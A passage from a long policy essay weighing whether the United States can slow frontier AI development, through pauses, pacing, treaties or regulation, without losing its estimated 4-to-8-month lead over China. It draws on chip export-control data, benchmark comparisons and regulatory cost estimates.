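In July, Anthropic urged Washington to tighten export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation, keeps its compute advantage, and has its best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Stopping distillation should lengthen the American lead. But if China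 no longer learned from American models, an American slowdown would no longer slow China too, so each month of delay would use up more of the lead.

It is unclear how Amodei would get his extra year or two. The most concrete limit in his November essay is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A country with a 7-month lead could accept that delay and stay ahead. A delay of a year or two would require longer waiting periods, which Amodei would let a government agency impose, or additional limits. Without Chinese cooperation, a delay that long would probably use up the whole lead.

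Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be too short. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, and says the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He thinks the US should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

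Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also wants to pause at home while restricting China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she called in December for an immediate halt to developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. Ending chip sales would keep the US from supplying China's AI companies while slowing its own. Halting data centres is harder to reconcile with staying ahead. If Parrack is right that the US has enough extra compute to slow its research without losing its lead, it should keep building data centres during the slowdown, since China will.

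### A shorter lead, or a pause that lasts too long

All of these plans depend on estimates of the lead, which could be wrong. Suppose the US thinks it leads by 7 months and delays by 4, while China's pace stays the same. If the true lead is 5 months, the US is still first by a month, but if it is 3, China is first by a month. Such a mistake would matter little under Alexander's rules, because a delay of a few days changes the order only in a near tie. Parrack's version could also keep the US ahead despite the mistake, as long as the compute advantage is real. Lifland's fallback of going as slowly as possible without losing is the most vulnerable to such a mistake, because it deliberately leaves little margin.

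A government deciding whether to slow down also needs to know how large the gap would be after it did, rather than how large it is today, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. The size of that future gap depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from American models, smuggled chips and espionage.

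A government could reduce the risk of losing its lead by slowing down only while the lead stays above some minimum, but it would have to be able to end the slowdown in time. For example, if a complete pause began with a 7-month lead over China, and China carried on at its old pace, the lead would be gone after 7 months. If companies needed 2 months to get back to full speed, the government would have to end the pause by the end of month 5. If its information about China were 2 months old, it would have to make that decision using evidence from the end of month 3, when China was still 4 months behind. And if Congress needed a year to repeal the pause, it would have to start 7 months before the pause began.

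A pause written into law therefore needs an expiry date, or an agency with the power to lift it. There is some evidence that the government can reverse itself quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the two models Anthropic suspended in June to comply with export controls were back after 18 days. But that suspension interrupted an existing service. A company that has stopped training for a year may have lost staff and cancelled chip orders, and would need longer to recover.

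In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. He prefers pacing because a government can adjust the speed as risks change, though he complains that nobody has yet settled how it would work. A cap on research compute is probably the easiest form of pacing to reverse, because the researchers stay in their jobs and the chips stay in use. A government could raise the cap whenever a Chinese company gets close, but if that happens just as the models become dangerous, it could end the slowdown when it is needed most.

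## The case that being first is the wrong goal

Some critics think that asking who will be first leads to bad policy. Their case doesn't depend on China staying behind if the US slowed down, because they doubt that being first is worth much, or they think the competition is more dangerous than losing it. Some of them want ordinary regulation at home whatever China does, while others want a treaty and don't want the US to slow down alone.

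### What deregulation has to assume

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. Governments that hold it plan to win first and tidy up later. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the plan makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

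- A temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
- Being first adds more to a country's security than lightly governed development takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the American lead fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the US had roughly ten times as much AI compute as China and almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri's explanation is that AI spreads quickly because costs fall, companies publish their models and researchers change jobs.

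Score gaps, however, are a poor measure of how many months behind a country is. Nobody can score above 100%, so the gap on a test shrinks as both countries' models approach the top, even if the follower reaches each score as late as before. And if Abiri is right that the lead is short, a rule is more likely to change which country is first. He can accept that, since he thinks whoever falls behind soon catches up. That would include the US, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if being ahead for a year brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence.

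Abiri argues that well-designed rules can even speed companies up. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, as the agency got fixed deadlines and the resources to meet them. But even a 9.9-month review would use up a 7-month lead if it held up development. Abiri also admits that bad rules are costly, and mentions the Dodd-Frank banking law, which added over $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. This part of his argument can't defend rules that are meant to slow developers down, such as a pause.

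He tests the claim about security over three periods. In the near term he worries about fake media and cyberattacks. The remedies he favours, such as labels that show where an image came from, need legal backing. Within a few years AI may help small groups make biological weapons, so someone has to screen DNA orders and test models. Later, a system at or above human level might escape control, and nobody could recall it.

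The near-term argument is sound but has little to do with the race, since labelling fake videos doesn't delay anyone's next model. The biological argument is harder for a single country to act on, because an American testing law can't stop a Chinese company from releasing an open-weight model that gives the same dangerous help.

Abiri also answers arguments for reaching human-level AI first. One is that democracies must get there first to build in good values. He replies that models leak, so an authoritarian government would only need to obtain the democratic model and alter it. Another is that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. He replies that these researchers have full access to today's models and still can't fix them, and that biologists kept making discoveries after they adopted strict rules for recombinant DNA work following their 1975 Asilomar conference.

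The third argument is that a leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries help everybody, so the careful country loses ground and its rivals benefit. Abiri points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he says steered research towards defence and stigmatised offensive programmes. But the convention is a treaty with inspections, so it supports the case for limits that rivals accept together and offers little support for a country accepting them alone.

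### No finish line

The space race had a clear end point, which was landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition in AI has no end point, because there is always another capability to build and rivals soon copy the last one. They say that the only lasting way to win would be to use a temporary lead to conquer China or permanently disable it, and that officials who have this in mind should admit it openly.

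Arbel and Tokson add that a country that speeds up may speed up its rival too. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the model's release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that knowledge spreads more slowly when it depends on factories and manufacturing skill, and that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades.

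Recursive self-improvement is the most obvious way that a short lead in AI could become a long one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns from it, and think shortages of hardware and electricity would hold it back. If so, China would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote this in May 2026, and Amodei says self-improvement started to speed up progress that summer. Even if they are right about diminishing returns, a temporary lead can last long enough for a country to do something irreversible with it.

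Two countries can compete indefinitely and still reach advanced AI on different dates, so we can still forecast which will be first. Arbel and Tokson mainly dispute how much policy should depend on which country that is. They think an American lead is worth having, as in any other industry, but that governments should weigh it against the harms of unregulated development, as they do for drugs or cars.

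Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke went further in a 2025 article for The Wire China, arguing that China was not racing towards artificial general intelligence, since its leaders cared more about spreading AI through the economy. They wrote that the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue against regulation at home.

Even if Beijing isn't trying to beat the United States to advanced AI, China could still get there first. Chinese companies would only have to keep improving their products while American companies stood still.

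A race can do harm even if only one side believes in it. An American company that skips safety tests for fear of China has an untested model, whether or not the fear was justified. This fits Arbel and Tokson's argument, which treats the belief as part of the problem. Each country's investment looks hostile to the other, which then invests more, so a mistaken belief in a race creates a real one. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. These critics therefore make a good case that racing is dangerous, but a much weaker one about which country would reach advanced AI first.

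### Racing as the main danger

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list three ways a race could end badly for the US: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humans could lose control of AI.

A war could start because AI is harder to count than missiles. Two governments might each believe they would win, or one might attack because it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and his co-authors also see reasons to doubt that war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the two countries might fight over the island anyway.

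The argument about loss of control starts from the claim that unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI. A race therefore favours whoever takes the least care, and leaves everyone less time and money for alignment research. It also makes officials more willing to risk losing control of AI if they come to think that losing to a rival would be just as bad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the US to race so that it would have a lead it could use for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this depends on the government using the lead that way, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Their objection is a fair criticism of a plan to race now and slow down later, but it has less force against a law that requires the slowdown.

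They are sceptical of a worldwide moratorium, though, because they doubt that governments would accept the monitoring and expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They would rather have countries share safety research, or have one country publish its own if the others won't. During the Cold War the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Sharing safety research need not delay anyone, but it could still shrink the US lead, because methods that make a model do what its developers want also tend to make it more useful.

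### The treaty route

People who want a pause mostly ask for one that includes China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI they already have. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* also asked Trump and Xi for a treaty. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) supports a slowdown but argues that it doesn't work if one country tries alone.

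When Bessent says "the Chinese won't pause," he is therefore responding to a proposal that most of these people don't make. To answer them, he would have to show that China would refuse a deal or break it. If both countries kept to a deal and delayed by the same amount, the US would keep the same lead in months, however long the slowdown lasted.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) argues that American companies must first agree on what counts as a slower pace, which could mean a limit on models' capabilities or on research compute. Outsiders must then be able to check compliance, though Leicht and Singer, who work at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, call the science of verification "nascent". The government must also back the arrangement and eventually extend it abroad. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may drop its opposition to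 slowing down if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

A treaty needs limits that a suspicious rival can measure. Compute is the natural choice, because the data centres that train frontier models are hard to hide. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the few companies that make AI chips hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the totals with the data centres each country declares, then check satellite images and electricity use for undeclared ones.

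American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they would read internal messages, code and computing logs, and question staff. That would let them enforce limits more precise than a cap on chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own. None of this needs new technology. Choussat and Khoja note that the United States and Russia sent inspectors to count each other's warheads for more than two decades.

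This is a good answer to the objection that nobody has invented a way to verify a slowdown, though no two rival governments have tried anything like it with AI. But unlike inspectors who count warheads, inspectors who read Anthropic's code may well learn how to build what they are inspecting. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can steal most of these secrets anyway. Even so, a government that values its lead would be giving much of it to the inspectors, and if the treaty collapsed, the two countries might restart almost level.

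### Cheating

A secret project could win only if it stayed secret long enough. Suppose both countries stop when the US is 7 months ahead, and China secretly carries on at half its normal speed because it can hide only some of its chips. It would need 14 months to catch up. If inspectors caught it after 6 months, it would have gained 3 months and the US would still be 4 ahead. If American companies then took 2 months to restart while China went at full speed, the US would still be 2 months ahead. So verification can be imperfect, as long as it detects cheating quickly relative to the size of the lead.

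China would also have reason to worry, because if the US cheated in the same way for 6 months, the US lead would grow from 7 months to 10. Even a freeze that both countries honored would keep China in second place, and Salib thinks China won't accept that permanently.

A hidden project would also become more dangerous over time, as better algorithms let it do more with the same chips. That may be one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Chips that buyers have already smuggled or stockpiled are harder to trace than new ones. Abiri favours international oversight but concedes that AI development in commercial clouds is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. If inspectors get real access and the chip records are good, critics of the race can therefore answer the objection about secret projects for a slowdown of a year or two, but not yet for one that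 lasts decades.

They also need a response to cheating. The mildest is to resume development, which works only if the honest side can still win. Choussat and Khoja mention harsher ones, such as cutting off chip supplies or sabotaging training runs with cyberattacks. Rendall and his co-authors are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and an attack on data centres could start the war they want to avoid.

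Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) treats trust as unnecessary and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise relies on self-interest. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about its own.

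The think tank proposed starting with an emergency channel, regular talks on pacing and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat". Chinese state television had called for distinguishing such threats from mere technological competition. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had suggested the more modest step of exchanging information about emerging dangers and how to test for them. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline and a dialogue, which are closer to these first steps than to a treaty because neither sets a limit for inspectors to verify.

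## How large the American lead is

Estimates of the American lead published in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, and some are percentages, which can't be converted into time. How long the US could be delayed and still stay ahead depends on which estimate is closest to the truth.

### Months behind

The estimate with the clearest method comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

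A gap measured this way grows by a day each day until the next strong Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. An estimate therefore understates the American lead if it is made in the week of a big Chinese release, and overstates it if made the week before. In December 2025, when Epoch's data end, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April of that year, so the gap was about 8 months.

The scores are rough. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the highest-scoring Chinese models of 2025, a score of 145.3, with a margin of error from 139.8 to 153.2. It also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The margin of error for Qwen3-Max therefore covers almost a year of progress.

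According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been 4 months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is a reasonable but indirect measure of the gap between the countries.

The American lead fell from 7 months to 4, probably mainly because American progress sped up. China has hardly narrowed the gap in capability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 8.7 index points ahead of Qwen3-Max at the end of 2025, and the open-weight models of 2026 were 8 points behind on average. At 14 points a year, American companies would have needed almost 7 months to gain 8 points, but in 2026 they seem to have done it in about 4.

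The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does its own testing, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek's newest model was about 8 months behind the leading American ones. In July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited that figure and suggested that the lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and had just placed above it in a popular ranking of text models. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought the gap might now be a matter of "weeks".

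The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. In *On Kimi K3*, he put the model at least 4 months behind, with 6 as his best guess. He agreed that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". He thought the model was probably better at benchmarks than at practical work, and noted that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, which typically meant generating much more text per answer than American models do in similar tests.

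### Percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, found a gap of 6% between American and Chinese AI in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%.

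That figure also comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, from a report of 5 October by its analyst Robert Lea. The Chinese news site 观察者网 gave the scores behind it in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). On LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of 2.3 points, or just under 3% of the higher score. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and Lea warned that such rankings change.

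Converting the 3% gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1, which could have been three weeks or a year earlier. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out later in October. It scored 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is a gap of about 20%, calculated the way Bloomberg did.

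Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead in March at 2.7% and called the gap "effectively closed". Rogelberg (2026) reported that the index used scores from the voting site Arena. These scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference in points between two models is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink every percentage gap without changing any prediction about which answer people prefer. In Arena's ranking for building web pages, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631. Kimi's lead is also about 3%, and by the usual chess formula it means that people would prefer Kimi's page about 57% of the time.

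### Why the estimates disagree

Kimi K3 outscored every American model in a ranking for web pages, which no Chinese model had led before, The Decoder reported. But it was far behind at other tasks. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%.

Kimi K3 was also well behind at hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart tested it in July for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

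Kimi K3's weaker results on hard mathematics and long technical tasks are probably more relevant than its web design results, because those tasks are closer to the research that advanced AI would have to do.

Public tests also miss models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Dating that level of capability from Fable 5's release therefore understates the American lead by about two months. Chinese companies have generally published their best models soon after finishing them, though that may be changing. In December, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releases, depending on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight and frontier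 systems.

The size of the lead also depends on whether an estimate looks back or ahead. Epoch measures the time since the US passed China's present level. A forecaster needs the time until China passes the present American level, which is the same only if China advances as fast as the US did. Suppose China is 8 points behind and the US gained those 8 points in 4 months. The lead is 4 months by Epoch's measure, but if China advances at 14 points a year, it will need almost 7 months to reach the present American level.

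The highest recent figure, up to 9 months, is a forecast of this kind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall that far behind because of export controls, immature software for Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Insiders have described delays of a similar size. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then aimed for the end of the year, and that new American restrictions could push it into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, the time between its top models could grow from 6 months to 12 or more, delaying Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. Moonshot can still release smaller updates like K3.1 in the meantime. Companies also sometimes exaggerate their difficulties when they want a rule relaxed.

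Some estimates from China are more optimistic. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months. RAND's researchers were among the Americans who expected parity too soon. In the spring of 2025 they wrote that China would probably match American model capabilities that year, but China ended the year about 8 months behind on Epoch's index.

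Together, the measurements suggest that released Chinese models were about 4 to 8 months behind in the second half of 2026. The lead was shorter or absent in some kinds of coding, and longer in mathematics and hacking. Counting unreleased models would probably add a month or two to the lead. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. If China didn't react, an 8-month lead would easily survive that delay, but a 4-month lead might not.

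### Chips

The American lead in compute, which Parrack puts at about 9 to 1, is much larger than the lead in models, partly because American chips are better. According to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

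Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Hudson cites an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that Huawei will produce about 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as Nvidia. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, the American advantage would be much more than 9 to 1. Part of the difference is that China has other chipmakers and Nvidia sells to the whole world, but Chinese developers must also be getting a good deal of their compute from foreign chips. They have bought these chips legally, smuggled them, and rented them in other countries.

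Chip smuggling grew as the rules tightened. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, thought the volume was still fairly low but expected it to rise. According to Epoch AI, newspaper investigations in 2024 found banned chips entering China on a wide scale. In June 2025 the center published Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which gives an updated plan for stopping the smuggling.

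Renting chips abroad was legal, and it may have mattered more for the best models. A Chinese company could pay a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to run its training on Nvidia chips that never entered China. Cornelißen cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3, which Axios took as evidence that the American lead had collapsed, depended heavily on American hardware.

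### The current rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It has both tightened and loosened them during 2026.

In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put into effect the H200 sales that Trump had announced the month before. BIS now considers each application for a licence to sell such chips to China, instead of presuming that it will refuse. The seller has to certify that there are enough chips for American customers, have the chips tested independently in the US, and check who will use them, including remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, a requirement BIS confirmed in guidance this year (Holland & Knight, 2026).

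A BIS rule on rented chips came into force on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" compute, equivalent to about 750 H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that data centres have 90 days before the new requirement applies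 to them.

The threshold leaves room for serving customers and running small experiments, but very little for training a frontier model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of 2025. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, would need a little over 5 months to do that much work. Epoch's more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same chips 7 years. A Chinese company could spread its work over several data centres that each stay under the limit, but training one model across distant sites is slow and difficult.

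How well it works will depend on enforcement. The Information has investigated more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, according to a headline on the page of its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. If each chip cost $35,000, that would be 200,000 chips. Several bills in Congress would go further than the present rules, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act (American Action Forum lists others). The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their chips stay where they are allowed to be.

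### From 31 to 1 to less than 2 to 1

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far chip sales and smuggling could erode the American advantage in compute. In its scenarios, the advantage ranges from about 31 to 1 down to less than 2 to 1.

A simple example shows how the ratio can fall so far. Suppose the US starts with 31 units of compute and China with 1, and Nvidia can't increase its chip production, so every chip China gets is one that American companies don't.

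| Share of American chips that goes to China | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1 | 31 to 1 |
| 3% | 30 | 2 | 15 to 1 |
| 10% | 28 | 4 | 7 to 1 |
| 32% | 21 | 11 | 1.9 to 1 |

The first few percent of American chips diverted to China would reduce the American lead the most, because China starts with so few. If smugglers diverted only 3%, the lead would halve. To bring it below 2 to 1, China would need almost a third of American chips, which is hard to imagine without large legal sales.

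If Nvidia could make extra chips for China, the US would keep its 31 units and China would need 14.5 more to bring the ratio down to 2 to 1. The January rule is meant to achieve something like this, since sellers have to certify that American customers have enough chips. That protects American companies from shortages, but Chinese companies still gain compute.

Parrack's 9 to 1 ratio lies between the extremes. In this simplified model, it would correspond to China getting about 7% of American chips, though the comparison is rough because he and the Institute for Progress calculated their figures differently. The comparison still suggests that his main reason for thinking the US has room to slow down depends on policy. If Washington approved enough chip sales to China to cut the advantage to 2 to 1, a leading American company might have no more compute than its Chinese rival, because five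 American companies share the American total.

### Doubts about the controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that gaps in enforcement are only part of the reason. People who take this view usually cite China's strengths in efficiency, talent and energy, and its growing chip industry.

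There is good evidence that Chinese developers use compute efficiently. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model came out three months later and scored only 5 points lower. Some of that may be due to distillation, and repeating a result always takes less compute than achieving it first. But a developer that needs so much less compute to stay close can tolerate a large disadvantage in chips. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks it is too early to say whether leaner Chinese methods or American companies' heavy spending on Nvidia chips will produce better results.

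China also has plenty of skilled people. Rogelberg reported that it leads the world in AI patents and publications. But Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own and should rely less on improving existing approaches. A country can follow the leader closely by improving other people's ideas, but to overtake the leader it eventually has to develop new ones itself.

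China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US and builds power stations faster. Cheap power partly makes up for weak chips, because a company can run more of them to do the same work. But Chinese companies can't get enough chips, so for now cheap power helps them less than it might. If they could suddenly buy or make as many chips as they wanted, they could probably power them sooner than American companies could, and the American lead in compute would shrink quickly.

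The controls could plausibly speed up Chinese chipmaking by sending Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. Many countries have built industries behind trade barriers this way. So far the effect has been modest. The US began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022, and four years later Hudson expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

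As with the chip sales, the effect of the controls depends largely on how soon advanced AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, the controls will probably have lengthened the American lead. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may by then have a chip industry that the controls helped to create, which would leave the US with a much smaller compute advantage to rely on if it slowed down.

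## How much delay AI rules cause

The AI laws now in force in the US and Europe would not erase even a 4-month American lead, because none of them sets a waiting period before a developer can train or release a model. Several proposals from 2026 would make developers wait. How much this would slow them down depends mostly on whether they can keep working on their next model while they wait.

### Laws that require disclosure

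California's SB 53, in full the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold above Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5. Most of the duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which have to:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year
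- publish a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its release, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

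Developers don't need the state's permission for anything on this list. They can publish the report on the day they release the model, and they can use the model in their own research before that. The law does make them follow their own frameworks, so a company that has promised to stop training after a bad test result is now legally required to stop. But the company can change its framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

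The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has nearly the same definitions and duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

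Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. A company that finds compliance slow can release its model in America first, which makes Europeans wait but doesn't delay the company's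 next model.

### Alexander's arithmetic

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such laws in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He looked at two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, and estimated that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million. He supposed that a big company would need $25 million to do the same work because it pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who work in AI labs told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1%.

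He allowed perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expected to require outside audits and chips that report their location. If the US could, without the rules, train a model 10 times as big as China's best, it could train one about 9.8 times as big with them.

If the US compute advantage puts it one to two years ahead, as Alexander thought, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to that lead, then reducing the advantage from 10:1 to 9.8:1 shortens the lead by 3 to 6 days.

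He considered what would happen if his estimate were ten times too low, so that each rule added 10% to the cost of training, and ten such rules passed. Together they would double that cost and cut the advantage to 5 to 1, which he conceded might tip a close race. By the same conversion, the US would lose about 4 to 7 months, roughly its whole measured lead in models.

### Krishnan's reply

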